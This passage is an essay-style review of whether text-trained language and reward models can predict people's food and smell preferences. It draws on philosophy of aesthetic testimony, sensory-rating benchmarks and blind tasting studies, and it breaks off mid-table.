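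People born blind offer a partial comparison with text-only models. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises psychological studies showing that people born blind learn something about how things look, including shape and texture, from language and inference, but have marked difficulty sorting animals by colour. They can also draw on touch and hearing, which a text-only model lacks.

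Philosophers still disagree about whether any of this amounts to meaning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) concludes that symbols may get their meaning from other symbols, while *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats the claim that text is ungrounded. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) treats a word's link to sensory experience as only one of several kinds of grounding, and argues that Harnad's proposal does not solve the problem he posed. The more important limit for predicting choices is that text preserves only the relations people write about. For example, people often compare lemons with limes but hardly ever compare two batches of the same supermarket yogurt.

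### The demand for first-hand experience

Kant wrote in 1790 that if a man does not find a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it will not make him agree inwardly. In 1980 the philosopher Richard Wollheim stated what he called the acquaintance principle, that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and can pass from one person to another only "within very narrow limits". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) surveys the debate that followed. Pessimists deny that anyone can legitimately form an aesthetic judgement on another person's word, while optimists think people sometimes can.

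The way people talk about food seems to support the pessimistic view that a description can carry little of a taste. Ninan (2024), in *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates*, gives the example of a guest at a dessert party who calls the crème caramel delicious. Listeners assume she has tasted it, and if she is only repeating what others told her, she ought to say so.

Some philosophers have extended the principle to food. Carolyn Korsmeyer writes that nobody can decide whether a soup is well seasoned without sipping it. Meskin and Robson (2015) disagree in *Taste and Acquaintance*. Someone who has eaten one Oreo has a very good idea what the next will taste like, so she doesn't have to taste it to judge it. She may not even need to have tasted anything similar. David Lewis suggested that extremely precise brain surgery could in principle give a person the same knowledge of Vegemite as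 eating it would.

These examples don't rule out a weaker principle, that a person must have experienced saltiness, or something close to it, to know that a soup tastes salty. Meskin and Robson illustrate it with Bland Mary, who has read everything about the science of taste but has eaten only bland food. They leave open what she fails to know, but point out that the same answer applies to redness for someone raised in a black-and-white room, and people still rely on one another's reports of colour. A language model is in much the same position as Bland Mary, though it has read more. Even if she cannot know what salt tastes like, she might be excellent at predicting which soup a panel will prefer.

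Meskin and Robson then defend learning about taste from other people. Water companies employ professional tasters and diners read reviews, which would make little sense if reports of taste were worthless. They also note that a person about to try a dish can't naturally say "this tastes delicious", because "tastes" implies that she has already tried it. She can say "this will taste delicious" on the same evidence, because that is only a forecast, as is a reward model's score.

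Some pessimists accept that second-hand judgements can be correct. Robert Hopkins thinks that testimony can make aesthetic knowledge available but that a further norm forbids people to use it. For C. Thi Nguyen, the point of engaging with art is to form one's own judgement, so deferring to someone else is like taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon. Both views give people a reason to see a painting for themselves, but neither gives a reason to expect that someone who relies on reports will be wrong about it. Others hold that aesthetic knowledge itself requires acquaintance with the work. Sauchelli's *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (2023) defends this principle against supposed counterexamples from conceptual art.

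Aaron Meskin argues that reports about art are often unreliable, partly because snobbery makes people insincere. Preference data can be unreliable for the same reason if the judges want to look discerning.

### Knowing a taste and predicting a choice

The arguments from grounding and acquaintance concern what a judge knows or understands about a taste, not how well she can predict what other people will like. A shopkeeper who has never tasted peanut butter because of an allergy can learn from her sales which ones customers buy again. She may well predict this better than a peanut lover who assumes that everybody wants as much salt as he does. In Kant's example, a hundred voices praising a poem may not make a man find it beautiful, but they are good evidence of what the next hundred readers will think.

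Ranalli (2023) draws a related distinction for art in *Knowledge of things and aesthetic testimony*. Testimony can give someone knowledge of truths about a painting, but seeing it up close gives her further kinds of knowledge. A reward model could lack all of these further kinds and still predict people's preferences correctly.

People can also predict their own enjoyment better when they know how somebody else reacted. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) reports an experiment in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to TIME, some saw the man's photograph and a short profile with details such as his height and favourite film. Others saw only the rating another woman had given her own date with him, and their predictions were more accurate. A second experiment, in which students predicted how they would feel about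 a peer's evaluation of them, had the same result. In both experiments, participants had expected the description to be more useful. The speed-dating experiment was small, with 33 women, and neither experiment involved food, so they show only that another person's reaction can improve such predictions.

A rating reflects whatever the rater reacted to, including things that no profile mentions, but only for what she tried. A reward model also has to score dishes that nobody has rated, and for those it has only the description. A cook can taste a new soup and notice that it needs salt, but she loses that advantage if she has to judge from the same recipe as the model. Her experience of other soups may still help her imagine this one, but she can't learn from it what the recipe leaves out.

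### Two yogurts with one label

Take two plain yogurts with the same ingredients and nutrition figures on their labels. One maker stops the fermentation early, while the other lets it run until the yogurt is sharp and slightly grainy. Large panels give the mild yogurt an average of 7 on the nine-point scale and the sharp one an average of 4. A model that receives only the label has identical inputs for both, so it must give both the same predicted rating, $s$. If the yogurts are equally common, its average squared error is

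$$\tfrac12(7-s)^2+\tfrac12(4-s)^2=(s-5.5)^2+2.25$$

The best prediction is therefore 5.5, which is wrong by 1.5 points for each yogurt. Measuring errors by their size instead of their square doesn't help, because every prediction from 4 to 7 is then wrong by 1.5 points on average.

More ratings of the same kind only bring the model's prediction closer to 5.5. Suppose individual ratings of each yogurt have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the model learns from randomly chosen tubs. With 10 ratings, its typical error in predicting the panel averages (the square root of the average squared error) is about 1.70 points. With 1,000 ratings it is 1.50, and with a million it is still 1.50.

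The same holds for any predictor $f$ that receives a description $x$ and predicts liking $y$:

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-f(x))^2\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average variance in liking among cases that share a description. It does not depend on the size of the network or how developers train it. The same limit applies to a person with a superb palate who reads the label without opening the tub.

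Pairwise choices don't solve this problem. The two yogurts get the same score whatever the network's weights are, so a Bradley-Terry model predicts a 50% chance for each, even if nine diners in ten choose the mild one. The model also learns nothing from these choices, because any change to its weights changes both scores equally.

Missing information can look like disagreement between people. Suppose half the diners get the mild yogurt and half get the sharp one, and everyone compares theirs with a rice pudding that they all rank between the two. Diners choose the item labelled "yogurt" in half of the comparisons. They would also do so if everyone had eaten the same yogurt and only half preferred it to the pudding. An analyst with only the labels and the choices can't tell these cases apart. A personalised reward model could sort diners into taste groups based on which yogurt they happened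 to get.

The error falls only if the model receives information that differs between the yogurts, such as the fermentation time or a laboratory reading of acidity. A brand name would help if the model had information about how each maker ferments. A review that calls one of the yogurts sharp would also help, because a taster can describe what an ingredient list omits.

However, Meskin and Robson cite Adrienne Lehrer's work on wine, which found that non-experts did no better than chance at describing wines so that a partner could match the descriptions to the glasses. People were also no better at recognising their own descriptions than other people's. Meskin and Robson reply that ordinary vocabulary works well enough for coarser properties, such as whether a cake is sweet or a chilli hot. A reader could therefore use a review to tell a sharp yogurt from a mild one, but might get no help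 from one in choosing between two similar Rieslings.

The 1.5 points are specific to this invented pair. Two packets of the same factory-made biscuit usually taste alike, so a label that identifies the biscuit leaves out almost nothing about its taste. Only tastings can measure how much liking varies among real foods with the same description.

### Where the errors come from

Predictions from a description can go wrong because it leaves out details of the food, and also because the same food can taste different to different people, or to the same person at different times. Meskin and Robson collect the evidence for this variation. Genes affect how strongly people taste certain bitter substances, such as PROP, and help determine whether they can detect faint sourness. A significant share of people appear to be insensitive to MSG, the standard example of the savoury taste umami. Age, smoking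 and what a person has just eaten also affect taste. Noise in the ratings is a further source of error.

The yogurts show how these errors combine. The missing fermentation time contributes a variance of 2.25. Individual ratings of each yogurt had a standard deviation of 2, which is a variance of 4. Suppose that 1.5 of this comes from stable differences between people and 2.5 from noise, and that the tasters' deviations are independent of one another. The typical error of the best possible prediction, in points on the nine-point scale, is then:

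| What the predictor knows | One person's rating | Average of 100 people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The label | 2.50 | 1.51 |
| Everything about the yogurt | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Everything about the yogurt and each taster's stable tastes | 1.58 | 0.16 |

Averaging over people removes most of the error due to personal differences and noise, but barely reduces the error due to the label. A real model would add its own error to all of these figures.

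If incomplete descriptions are what mainly limits the model's predictions, foods with the same description should get different average ratings, and the differences should reappear with a new panel. More detailed descriptions should improve the predictions, while more ratings should soon stop helping. People should have trouble with the same foods as the model when they judge from the same description, but not when they eat the food.

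If personal differences matter most, a model could predict a panel's average rating well and still be wrong about individual tasters. A full chemical analysis of the food would not correct those errors, but a few of each taster's past ratings, or a test of her sensitivity to the bitter compound PROP, might. Her differences from other tasters should also reappear when she tastes the food again.

Noise would show up as the same person rating the same food differently on different occasions. More information about the food or the taster would not predict this variation, but averaging the person's repeated ratings would reduce it. An experiment can separate all three kinds of error only if it includes different foods with the same description and has the same people taste each food more than once.

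Stories and photographs provide another test because the model receives the work itself. If missing sensory information is what limits models, they should come closer to the reliability ceiling for stories than for food. The comparison is fair only if the models had similar amounts of preference data for both.

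## Experiments comparing language models' sensory judgements with people's

A language model cannot taste salt or sugar, but a researcher can ask it how similar they taste and compare its answer with people's. Marjieh and colleagues did this in 2023 for six kinds of sensation, using OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models received a written label for each stimulus, such as a colour's computer code, and rated how similar two stimuli were. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten answers per pair. The correlation with the human data, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship, varied widely:

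| Sensation | Number of stimuli | Best model's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 | .92 |
| Loudness | 8 | .89 |
| Colour | 14 | .89 |
| Consonants | 16 | .57 |
| Taste | 10 | .54 |
| Instrument timbre | 12 | .42 |

Pitch, loudness and colour can all be written as numbers, so a model may be able to calculate part of its answer from the label, which it can't do with a taste label such as "quinine".

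The taste result rests on ten samples: salt, a salt substitute, MSG, quinine (which is bitter), acid, sugar, an artificial sweetener, and mixtures of sugar with salt, acid and quinine. The human data come from an older experiment that recorded how often people mistook one sample for another. Marjieh and colleagues turned these mistakes into similarity scores with the formula

$$s_{xy}=\sqrt{\frac{p_{xy}\,p_{yx}}{p_{xx}\,p_{yy}}}$$

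where $p_{xy}$ is the share of the time that people took sample $x$ for sample $y$. Suppose they recognise salt 80% of the time and take it for the substitute 20% of the time, while they recognise the substitute 70% of the time and take it for salt 30% of the time. The similarity is then about .33.

Ten samples form only 45 pairs, and for some, such as sugar and artificial sweetener, it is easy to guess from the words alone how similar they taste. Marjieh and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of .48 to .61 for the taste correlation. If we treat the 45 pairs as a random sample of all the pairs of tastes they might have used, the usual formula gives a much wider interval, about .29 to .72. The taste data may also have been in the models' training data, since other researchers had already published it.

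The team also split its human raters for consonants into two halves, whose ratings correlated at only .46, so GPT-4's .57 was about as good as the data allowed. They report no such figure for taste, so the model's correlation of .54 there could fall short of 1 because of gaps in what the model learned or because of noise in the human data.

### Which words people taste

Later studies used thousands of words instead of ten samples. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,442 words by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini with two existing collections of ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people. The words were rated on 18 scales. Seven had no direct connection with the senses, such as how exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience a thing through a particular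 sense, such as a flower through smell. The other five covered actions with parts of the body, such as the torso.

For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 cases on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the action scales. All six of the sensory and action cases involved GPT-4. There was therefore no evidence of lower agreement for GPT-4 on four of the six senses, but there was for the other three models on all six.

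A second analysis compared how the models and people arrange words relative to one another, for example whether they place "pasta" closer to "noodles" than to "roses". Agreement was again lower for sensory features than for non-sensory ones, but the difference was only about an eighth of a standard deviation for the two OpenAI models, compared with about two and a half standard deviations for the two Google models. The OpenAI models showed a larger and more consistent weakness on the action scales. The results are therefore weaker evidence of a general sensory deficit than the paper's title suggests. All four models are also now several generations old.

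Qiu (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone and reporting that models' representations of concepts align with patterns of human brain activity. This work is about concepts in general, and a model that organises furniture and animals as people do could still contain little information about flavour.

The most useful figures on taste come from Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*. They had GPT-4, GPT-4o and two smaller models rate 3,611 common words from 0 to 5 for each sense, using the same instructions that human participants had received. For comparison, they repeatedly split the human raters into two groups of ten and correlated the groups' average ratings.

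| Sense | GPT-4 and people | GPT-4o and people | Two groups of ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | .474 | .479 | .474 |
| Smell | .574 | .575 | .562 |
| Touch | .697 | .604 | .757 |
| Vision | .690 | .439 | .696 |

On taste and smell, both large models agreed with people about as well as one group of people agreed with another, but a better model could agree more closely. If two groups of ten correlate at .474, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of all twenty a reliability of about .64. A perfect predictor would correlate with that average at the square root of .64, or about .80, which is well above .479.

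The ratings are also weak evidence about flavour. People's average taste rating was only 0.38 out of 5, and taste was the strongest sense for 124 of the 3,611 words. Much of the correlation therefore depends on how people and models rank words that hardly anyone associates with eating. Models could also overrate taste for words that do involve food. GPT-4o rated "teatime" 4.4 for taste, while people gave it 2.67. A high taste rating for "coffee" shows that a model associates the word with drinking, but not that it can identify coffee as bitter, let alone describe what over-brewing does to it.

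Single words are also ambiguous. "Sharp" suggests touch in a sentence about a knife and taste in one about cheddar. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, collected ratings for 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each. They found that ratings of a word by itself mostly reflect its dominant meaning. GPT-4's ratings of the words in context aligned "reasonably well" with people's.

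Asking for a rating may make models look more human than they are, because the question names the sense to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts, and reports a large and consistent gap between people and 21 models. Abstract concepts are very different from food, but a model that judges recipes also has to identify the relevant sensation without being told which sense to consider, as a cook does when they read "two tablespoons of vinegar" and immediately think the dish will be too sour.

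### Whether pictures help

Many current models train on images as well as text. Xu and colleagues found that the two models with visual training, GPT-4 and Gemini, were closer to people on scales related to vision, and also on touch. However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its visual training. Marjieh and colleagues had already found that GPT-4's advantage over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste, even though images contain little information about either of those. They attributed the improvement to better training on text.

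Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4 and GPT-4o to get around this problem. OpenAI does not publish the models' sizes, but the researchers inferred from the prices that the two are similar in size. GPT-4o handles sound and video as well as images. It did no better than GPT-4 on taste or smell, and considerably worse on vision.

Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing pairs in which developers had built a vision model directly on top of a text model. Their quiz has 1,400 multiple-choice questions, 100 of them about taste, with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. One question asks which food is least likely to taste bitter: coffee, bitter gourd, corn or green tea. Over the whole quiz, visual training raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points. On the taste questions the effect had no consistent direction:

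| Text model | Accuracy on taste questions | Vision model built on it | Accuracy on taste questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 65.0% | LLaVA1.6-Vicuna-7B | 70.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5% | LLaVA1.6-Mistral-7B | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.0% | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 86.0% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 88.0% | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 89.5% |

The best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, answered 92% and 91% of the taste questions correctly, compared with 86% for the human participants. The human figure is based on only 50 answers, two to each of 25 questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The questions may also have favoured Claude, since Yang and colleagues used it to suggest candidates, although they discarded most of its suggestions. Still, the models can clearly answer most questions about which foods are bitter or sweet.

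The models did worst on the visual questions, where the best model scored 61% and people scored 85%. Many of these questions require imagining an object being moved or changed, such as a rectangle being folded or a numeral being rotated, whereas the taste questions mostly require facts about familiar foods. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid questions that people often answer in writing, but people have written that coffee is bitter far more often than they have written that corn is.

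A second test by the same team shows that this knowledge can be partial. It measured whether a model's internal representation of a sensory word was closer to a synonym than to an antonym. Nearly all the models tested placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", and "salty" closer to "flavorless" than to "brackish". Opposites appear in similar sentences, since a soup can be salty or flavourless, and "sugarless" and "sugary" are also spelled similarly. The best overall score was 72%, but the models were older and smaller, so the test is poor evidence about current ones. Still, confusing "sugary" with "sugarless" would be a serious mistake for a model that scores food.

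### What blind people know about colour

People born blind have trouble sorting animals by colour, but Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which people born with limited vision represent colour concepts much as sighted people do.

Both findings could be right. Blind people often hear how colours relate to one another, such as that orange is close to red, but may seldom hear what colour a hippopotamus is. If text describes taste in the same way, a model would judge how sour relates to sweet well, and how sour a particular yogurt is much less well.

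Blind people are an imperfect comparison for language models, because they have their other senses and can question sighted friends, while a model has far more text to draw on. Xu and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training text is equivalent to 20,000 years of human reading. For food, people born without a sense of smell would be a closer comparison, since much of what we call flavour is aroma.

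### A thousand questions about smell

*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model configurations on 1,010 questions about smell. Some configurations were the same model with different amounts of time to reason. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 64.4% over eight tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 62.2%, and the weakest model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, scored 52.7%. More reasoning time added at most about two points, so the models seem to lack the relevant knowledge rather than the time to apply it. Stronger models released since then may score higher.

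The average conceals very different tasks:

| Task | Questions | Guessing | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this molecule have a smell? | 175 | 50% | 92.0% |
| Which of four words best describes it? | 175 | 25% | 80.0% |
| Which of two molecules smells stronger? | 175 | 50% | 74.9% |
| Which of two molecules smells more pleasant? | 175 | 50% | 74.9% |
| Which of 138 words apply to it? | 100 | partial credit | 42.2% |
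| How similar are two mixtures, on four levels? | 100 | 25% | 35.0% |
| Which human smell receptors does it activate? | 80 | partial credit | 52.8% |
| Which of four sources do these molecules come from? | 30 | 25% | 80.0% |

On the six tasks with a simple guessing rate, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 70.8%, compared with 37.5% for guessing. The last task sounds most like recognising a food by its smell. A model receives a list of molecules, from one for onion to 88 for chocolate, and picks the source. It can pass by recalling published analyses of chocolate, which is useful knowledge but a different skill from recognising chocolate by its smell.

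The mixture task matters more for cooking, because the aroma of any dish is a mixture. The models judged similarity by counting shared molecules. They were right about 85% of the time when two similar mixtures had nine molecules in common, and almost never when similar mixtures had few in common. People don't judge smells this way, since 9 of the 25 pairs they found strongly similar shared no molecules. No model did better than guessing on the pairs that people found similar. A model that compared dishes by counting shared ingredients would make the same kind of mistake.

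### Names, structures and word association

Makri and colleagues asked every question in two forms. One gave the molecule's name, such as ethyl hexanoate, and the other gave its structure in SMILES, a notation that writes atoms and bonds as a line of characters (CCCCCC(=O)OCC for ethyl hexanoate). All 21 configurations did better with names. The advantage ranged from 2.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 18.9 for Llama 3.3, and averaged about 7.

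Both forms identify the same molecule, but the notation shows its structure more explicitly. A model that worked out smells from structure should therefore do at least as well with the notation. The name helps more if the model relies on what people have written near it, because food chemists often write "ethyl hexanoate" in the same sentence as "fruity" but seldom use the notation there. Makri and colleagues conclude that the models access their knowledge of smells mainly through such word associations.

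"Spicy" was a correct answer to nine questions in the 138-word task, but 11 of the 21 configurations never chose it. In the reasoning the researchers examined, a model arrived at "spicy" only when it connected the molecule's name to perillaldehyde, a better-known related compound, and from there to cumin.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that some models read the notation badly. Llama 3.3 scored only 33.8% with it, barely above guessing, and a model cannot reason about a structure it cannot decipher. The strongest models kept more than 92% of their score, and the models' numerical ratings of pleasantness correlated with people's about equally well in both forms. Even a small gap would not prove that a model reasons from structure, because it may translate the notation into the name and then use the same associations.

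Testing language models on newly synthesised molecules that nobody has yet described would distinguish between these explanations better. A molecule's structure contains usable information about its odour, since specialised models trained on molecules can describe odours about as well as people do.

In the Sniff AI study (2024), participants smelled a scent and described it in their own words, and a language model tried to identify the scent from the description. According to Makri and colleagues, the model succeeded 27.5% of the time, was biased towards lemon and peppermint, and repeatedly failed to identify rosemary. The descriptions may have caused some of the errors. People did badly at matching one another's descriptions to wines, so they might have struggled with this task too.

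### Predicting which smell is more pleasant

The pleasantness task is the closest to what a reward model does, because the model must pick which of two molecules people prefer. For each of the 175 pairs, the right answer is the molecule with the higher average rating on a scale from 0 to 100. In one pair, ethyl hexanoate averaged 79.2 and 2-hydroxybenzaldehyde 29.7, and the three models whose answers Makri and colleagues print all chose correctly. Every pair matches a molecule from the upper half of the ratings with one from the lower half, at least 10 points apart, so the task leaves out the close calls that make up much of a cook's work.

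All 21 configurations scored between 70.3% and 74.9%. Llama 3.3, the weakest model overall, scored 72.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.3% at the setting that gave it the best overall result. With only 175 pairs, chance alone would produce differences of this size. General improvements in language models have brought little visible progress on this task, though they have helped with naming odours and identifying receptors.

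All the models got the same 104 pairs right and the same 25 wrong. Independent guesses would almost never produce 25 unanimous errors, so the models must have learned some of the same false associations, presumably from similar training text. In the intensity task, for example, people rated hexan-2-one at 72.4 for strength and pyrazine at 20.8, but all three models whose answers were printed chose pyrazine. Some compounds related to pyrazine have famously powerful aromas, which may be why the models chose it.

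The benchmark has no human baseline, so it is hard to say how good 75% is. People who knew the molecules only by name might do much worse, while people who could smell both samples might do better. Results from both groups are needed to show how much accuracy a judge loses by working from a description instead of smelling the samples.

### Why these tests do not measure liking

Even a perfect score on pleasantness would not mean that a model could judge food, because the ratings describe one molecule at a time. Butyric acid smells of vomit by itself, but it contributes to the flavour of Parmesan, and people who dislike the smell of the acid still enjoy the cheese. Pleasantness also depends on the amount, which answers to "which is more pleasant?" don't record.

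Similarity judgements don't capture preference. In the earlier example, half the drinkers want a sweetness of 3 and half want 7. They would all agree that drinks at 3 and 7 are far apart and that a drink at 5 lies between them. A model could reproduce all these judgements without being able to predict which drink anyone would order. That prediction also requires the position of each person's favourite on the map, which can't be worked out from the distances between drinks.

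Quiz questions have a related limit because they cover kinds of food. Knowing that coffee is more bitter than corn will not help a model choose between two coffees, or between two yogurts with the same label. Each question also needs a single right answer, which excludes the cases where people's tastes differ.

Failing these tests doesn't prove that a model can't predict people's food preferences either. A model could be wrong about pyrazine and every mixture in the benchmark and still predict which lasagne most people will prefer, because people write far more about lasagne than about pyrazine.

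## Tests against people who ate the food

The most direct way to test a model's judgement of food is to compare its predictions with ratings from people who ate the food without knowing what it was. These ratings are hard to get because food companies run most large tastings and keep the results private. NECTAR shares its ratings with researchers, and two studies have used them to test language models.

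### How NECTAR runs its tastings

NECTAR is part of the non-profit Food System Innovations. According to FoodNavigator-USA's *Taste gap narrows for plant-based dairy* (2026), NECTAR's mission is to speed up the shift from animal to plant protein, so it has an interest in plant-based products doing well against meat and dairy. This matters less for testing models, because the models had to rank plant-based products against one another.

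NECTAR held its first tastings at a test centre in Chicago in 2023. Untrained tasters rated 47 products, 41 of them fully plant-based, in five categories: burgers, hot dogs, bacon, chicken nuggets and chicken tenders. NECTAR then moved to restaurants in San Francisco and New York because, as Grist reported, it wanted a familiar setting. *Open-source benchmarking of plant-based and animal meats* (van den Bedem, Kuhl and Cotto, 2026) reports that 2,684 people tasted 121 plant-based meats and 14 best-selling animal products there in the winter of 2024–25. All the tasters ate meat, though a quarter called themselves flexitarians. Green Queen's *These Are the World’s Best Plant-Based Dairy Products, According to 2,000+ Non-Vegans* gives figures of 2,183 tasters and 98 products for the dairy round in autumn 2025.

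Nobody can judge ten burgers properly in one sitting, so each person tasted only some of the products in a category, over two sessions on separate days. NECTAR assigned the products using a balanced incomplete block design, in which every product is tasted equally often and every pair of products is tasted by the same number of people. This prevents a burger from scoring well just because it went to an unusually generous group.

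Tasters ate one product at a time, without knowing whether it contained meat. In the meat round, they ate each product in a simple dish, such as a burger in a bun with lettuce, tomato, onion, pickle and a condiment of their choice, or a meatball on spaghetti with red sauce. That is how people eat these foods, but pickle and plenty of ketchup make two patties harder to tell apart, and tasters who chose different condiments ate different dishes.

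After trying each product, the tasters rated overall liking, flavour, texture and appearance from 1 to 7. They also rated how similar the product was to the animal version and whether they would buy it. In the meat round, the animal products averaged 5.7 for liking, the best plant-based product in each category averaged 5.0, and plant-based products as a whole averaged 4.3. The smallest gap was 0.1 points, between a plant-based chicken fillet from Impossible and a real one from Perdue. Of the 103 people who rated both, 40% rated the real chicken higher, 32% rated the plant-based one higher, and 28% rated them the same, so most people rated one above the other even though the averages were nearly equal.

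van den Bedem and colleagues also looked at which attributes went with higher liking. The strongest were savouriness, aftertaste, juiciness and tenderness. A label lists none of these. A reader may be able to guess savouriness from salt and yeast extract, but tenderness also depends on how the factory processed the protein.

### Six language models and a simple rule

*What can large language models do for sustainable food?* used the Chicago ratings to test six language models available in 2024. Its first author, Anna Thomas, later led the work on TasteBench. Each model was given the ingredient lists and nutrition facts of two plant-based products in the same category and had to predict which one the panel had rated higher on a given attribute. The test covered seven attributes and was limited to the 495 comparisons in which the panel's ratings differed significantly.

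For comparison, the researchers wrote a rule for each attribute, based on earlier food science. By these rules, the product with more sodium for its weight is saltier, the one with more protein is meatier, the one with more fat is greasier and juicier, and the one with more sugar is sweeter. For overall satisfaction and purchase intent, the rule picks the product with the higher average of normalised fat and sodium content.

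OpenAI's o1-preview was the best of the six models across all the comparisons, but the rule did slightly better:

| What the panel rated | Pairs | o1-preview | Nutrition rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 85 | .64 | .73 |
| Purchase intent | 82 | .54 | .61 |
| Meatiness | 61 | .66 | .48 |
| Greasiness | 103 | .64 | .69 |
| Juiciness | 73 | .64 | .71 |
| Sweetness | 28 | .64 | .75 |
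| Saltiness | 63 | .75 | .73 |
| All seven | 495 | .64 | .67 |

The model had a clear lead only on meatiness, where protein content did no better than chance. On overall satisfaction, the gap between .64 and .73 is eight pairs out of 85, which could be due to chance. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none of the six models did significantly better than guessing on overall satisfaction or purchase intent.

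The rule uses only figures that the models also received, so the models' inability to taste cannot explain why they failed to beat it. Some models seem to have misinterpreted those figures. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was right about purchase intent for only 29% of the pairs. The same products recur in many pairs, which makes extreme scores more likely, but a result so far below 50% suggests that the model found a real pattern in the labels and applied it in reverse. It may have favoured products that looked healthier while the tasters preferred fat and salt, though the researchers did not test this.

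The models did better when the panel's preference was stronger. In the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in overall satisfaction, o1-preview scored .81. The researchers concluded that language models can be useful for such coarse predictions. However, the nutrition rule, which needs only simple arithmetic, scored .86 on the same pairs.

### Why recipes and menus looked easier

The same paper includes two tests in which the models predicted people's reactions to ordinary recipes and menus. The recipe test used 500 pairs of recipes from Food.com. The recipes in each pair had similar ingredients but significantly different average ratings, and the models had to pick the higher-rated one. In the menu test, people recruited online chose a dish from an imaginary restaurant's 36-item menu. Each model had rated the dishes from their titles, and it was right about a pair of dishes if the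 one it rated higher received more orders.

| Task | Did the people eat the food? | Best model | Average of all models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction, blind tasting | Yes | .64 | .49 |
| Recipe ratings | Not checked | .64 | .57 |
| Menu orders | No | .73 | .64 |

The models did best where people had only read about the food, as one would expect if text is a better guide to how people respond to text than to how they respond to flavour. The researchers similarly wrote that predicting actual taste from a recipe or product formulation needs further work.

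But the three tasks also differ in other ways, some of which could produce the same pattern. The menu included both pork ribs and salads, and guessing which will be more popular in America takes little knowledge of flavour. The two foods in each tasting pair were much more alike, for example two plant-based hot dogs.

On each menu, the researchers put the dishes that a model had invented above the original ones and sorted each group by that model's predicted ratings. If diners tend to choose from near the top of a list, this layout would also have made the predictions look more accurate than they were. Only about 50 people chose from each menu, and at least half of the pairs that counted differed by a single order. The wording also mattered, as o1-preview's accuracy rose from .56 with its own appetising descriptions on the menu to .70 when the researchers replaced them with plain lists of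 ingredients.

Many reviewers had presumably cooked the dish, so the recipe ratings are not a pure test of reading either. They had also chosen to cook it, so people who expected to dislike a recipe are mostly missing from its ratings. The best score on recipes, .64, is the same as the best score on overall satisfaction in the tastings, but only the recipe result was statistically significant, largely because that test had 500 pairs instead of 85.

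The type of food is another possible explanation. On recipes, GPT-4o judged 71% of pairs correctly when both dishes contained meat, but only 38% when both were vegetarian. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from just 24 pairs. But all the products in the tasting pairs were plant-based, so a general weakness on vegetarian food would have lowered the tasting scores even if the models had no particular difficulty with flavour.

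In the recipe test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose to 86% for the pairs with the largest gaps in rating, but the paper's percentages are only possible if that group contained seven pairs, of which the model got six right. The researchers also tested the models on 58 pairs of newer recipes, published behind a paywall after the models' release, to check whether they had memorised the ratings. GPT-4o's score fell from .64 to .55, while that of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from .51 to .74. With such large changes in opposite directions, it is hard to tell which model predicts recipe ratings best, let alone how much any of them had memorised.

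A cleaner experiment would use the same foods throughout. One group would read the labels and say which product they expected to like, another would eat the products blind and say which they liked, and the models would predict both sets of answers. If the models predicted the readers' answers much better than the eaters', the difference could not be due to the choice of foods.

### TasteBench's 935 pairs

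TasteBench draws on the restaurant tastings and is much larger than the earlier test. It covers 215 plant-based products in 24 categories, from bratwurst to yogurt. Pairing every product with every other in its category gives 935 pairs, and for each pair the model must predict which product the panel rated, on average, as more similar to the animal version. TasteBench includes pairs with close ratings, which the earlier study left out, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

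Thomas and colleagues tested two kinds of predictor. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5, language models that can also read images, answered without any training on the panel's ratings. The team also trained several small models on those ratings, including a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pairs of foods. It describes each food by a list of numbers $x$, computed from the ingredient list, six nutrients, a photograph, an estimate of the chemical composition and the broad product type. It then learns a weight for each number:

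$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(x_A-x_B)}}$$

This is a very small reward model trained on a panel's similarity ratings instead of preferences. The team predicted each product's rank using a version trained without that product. They also combined the Bradley-Terry model with Gemini in an ensemble, a weighted sum of the two models' scores.

| Predictor | Accuracy on all 935 pairs | 95% interval |
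|---|---|---|
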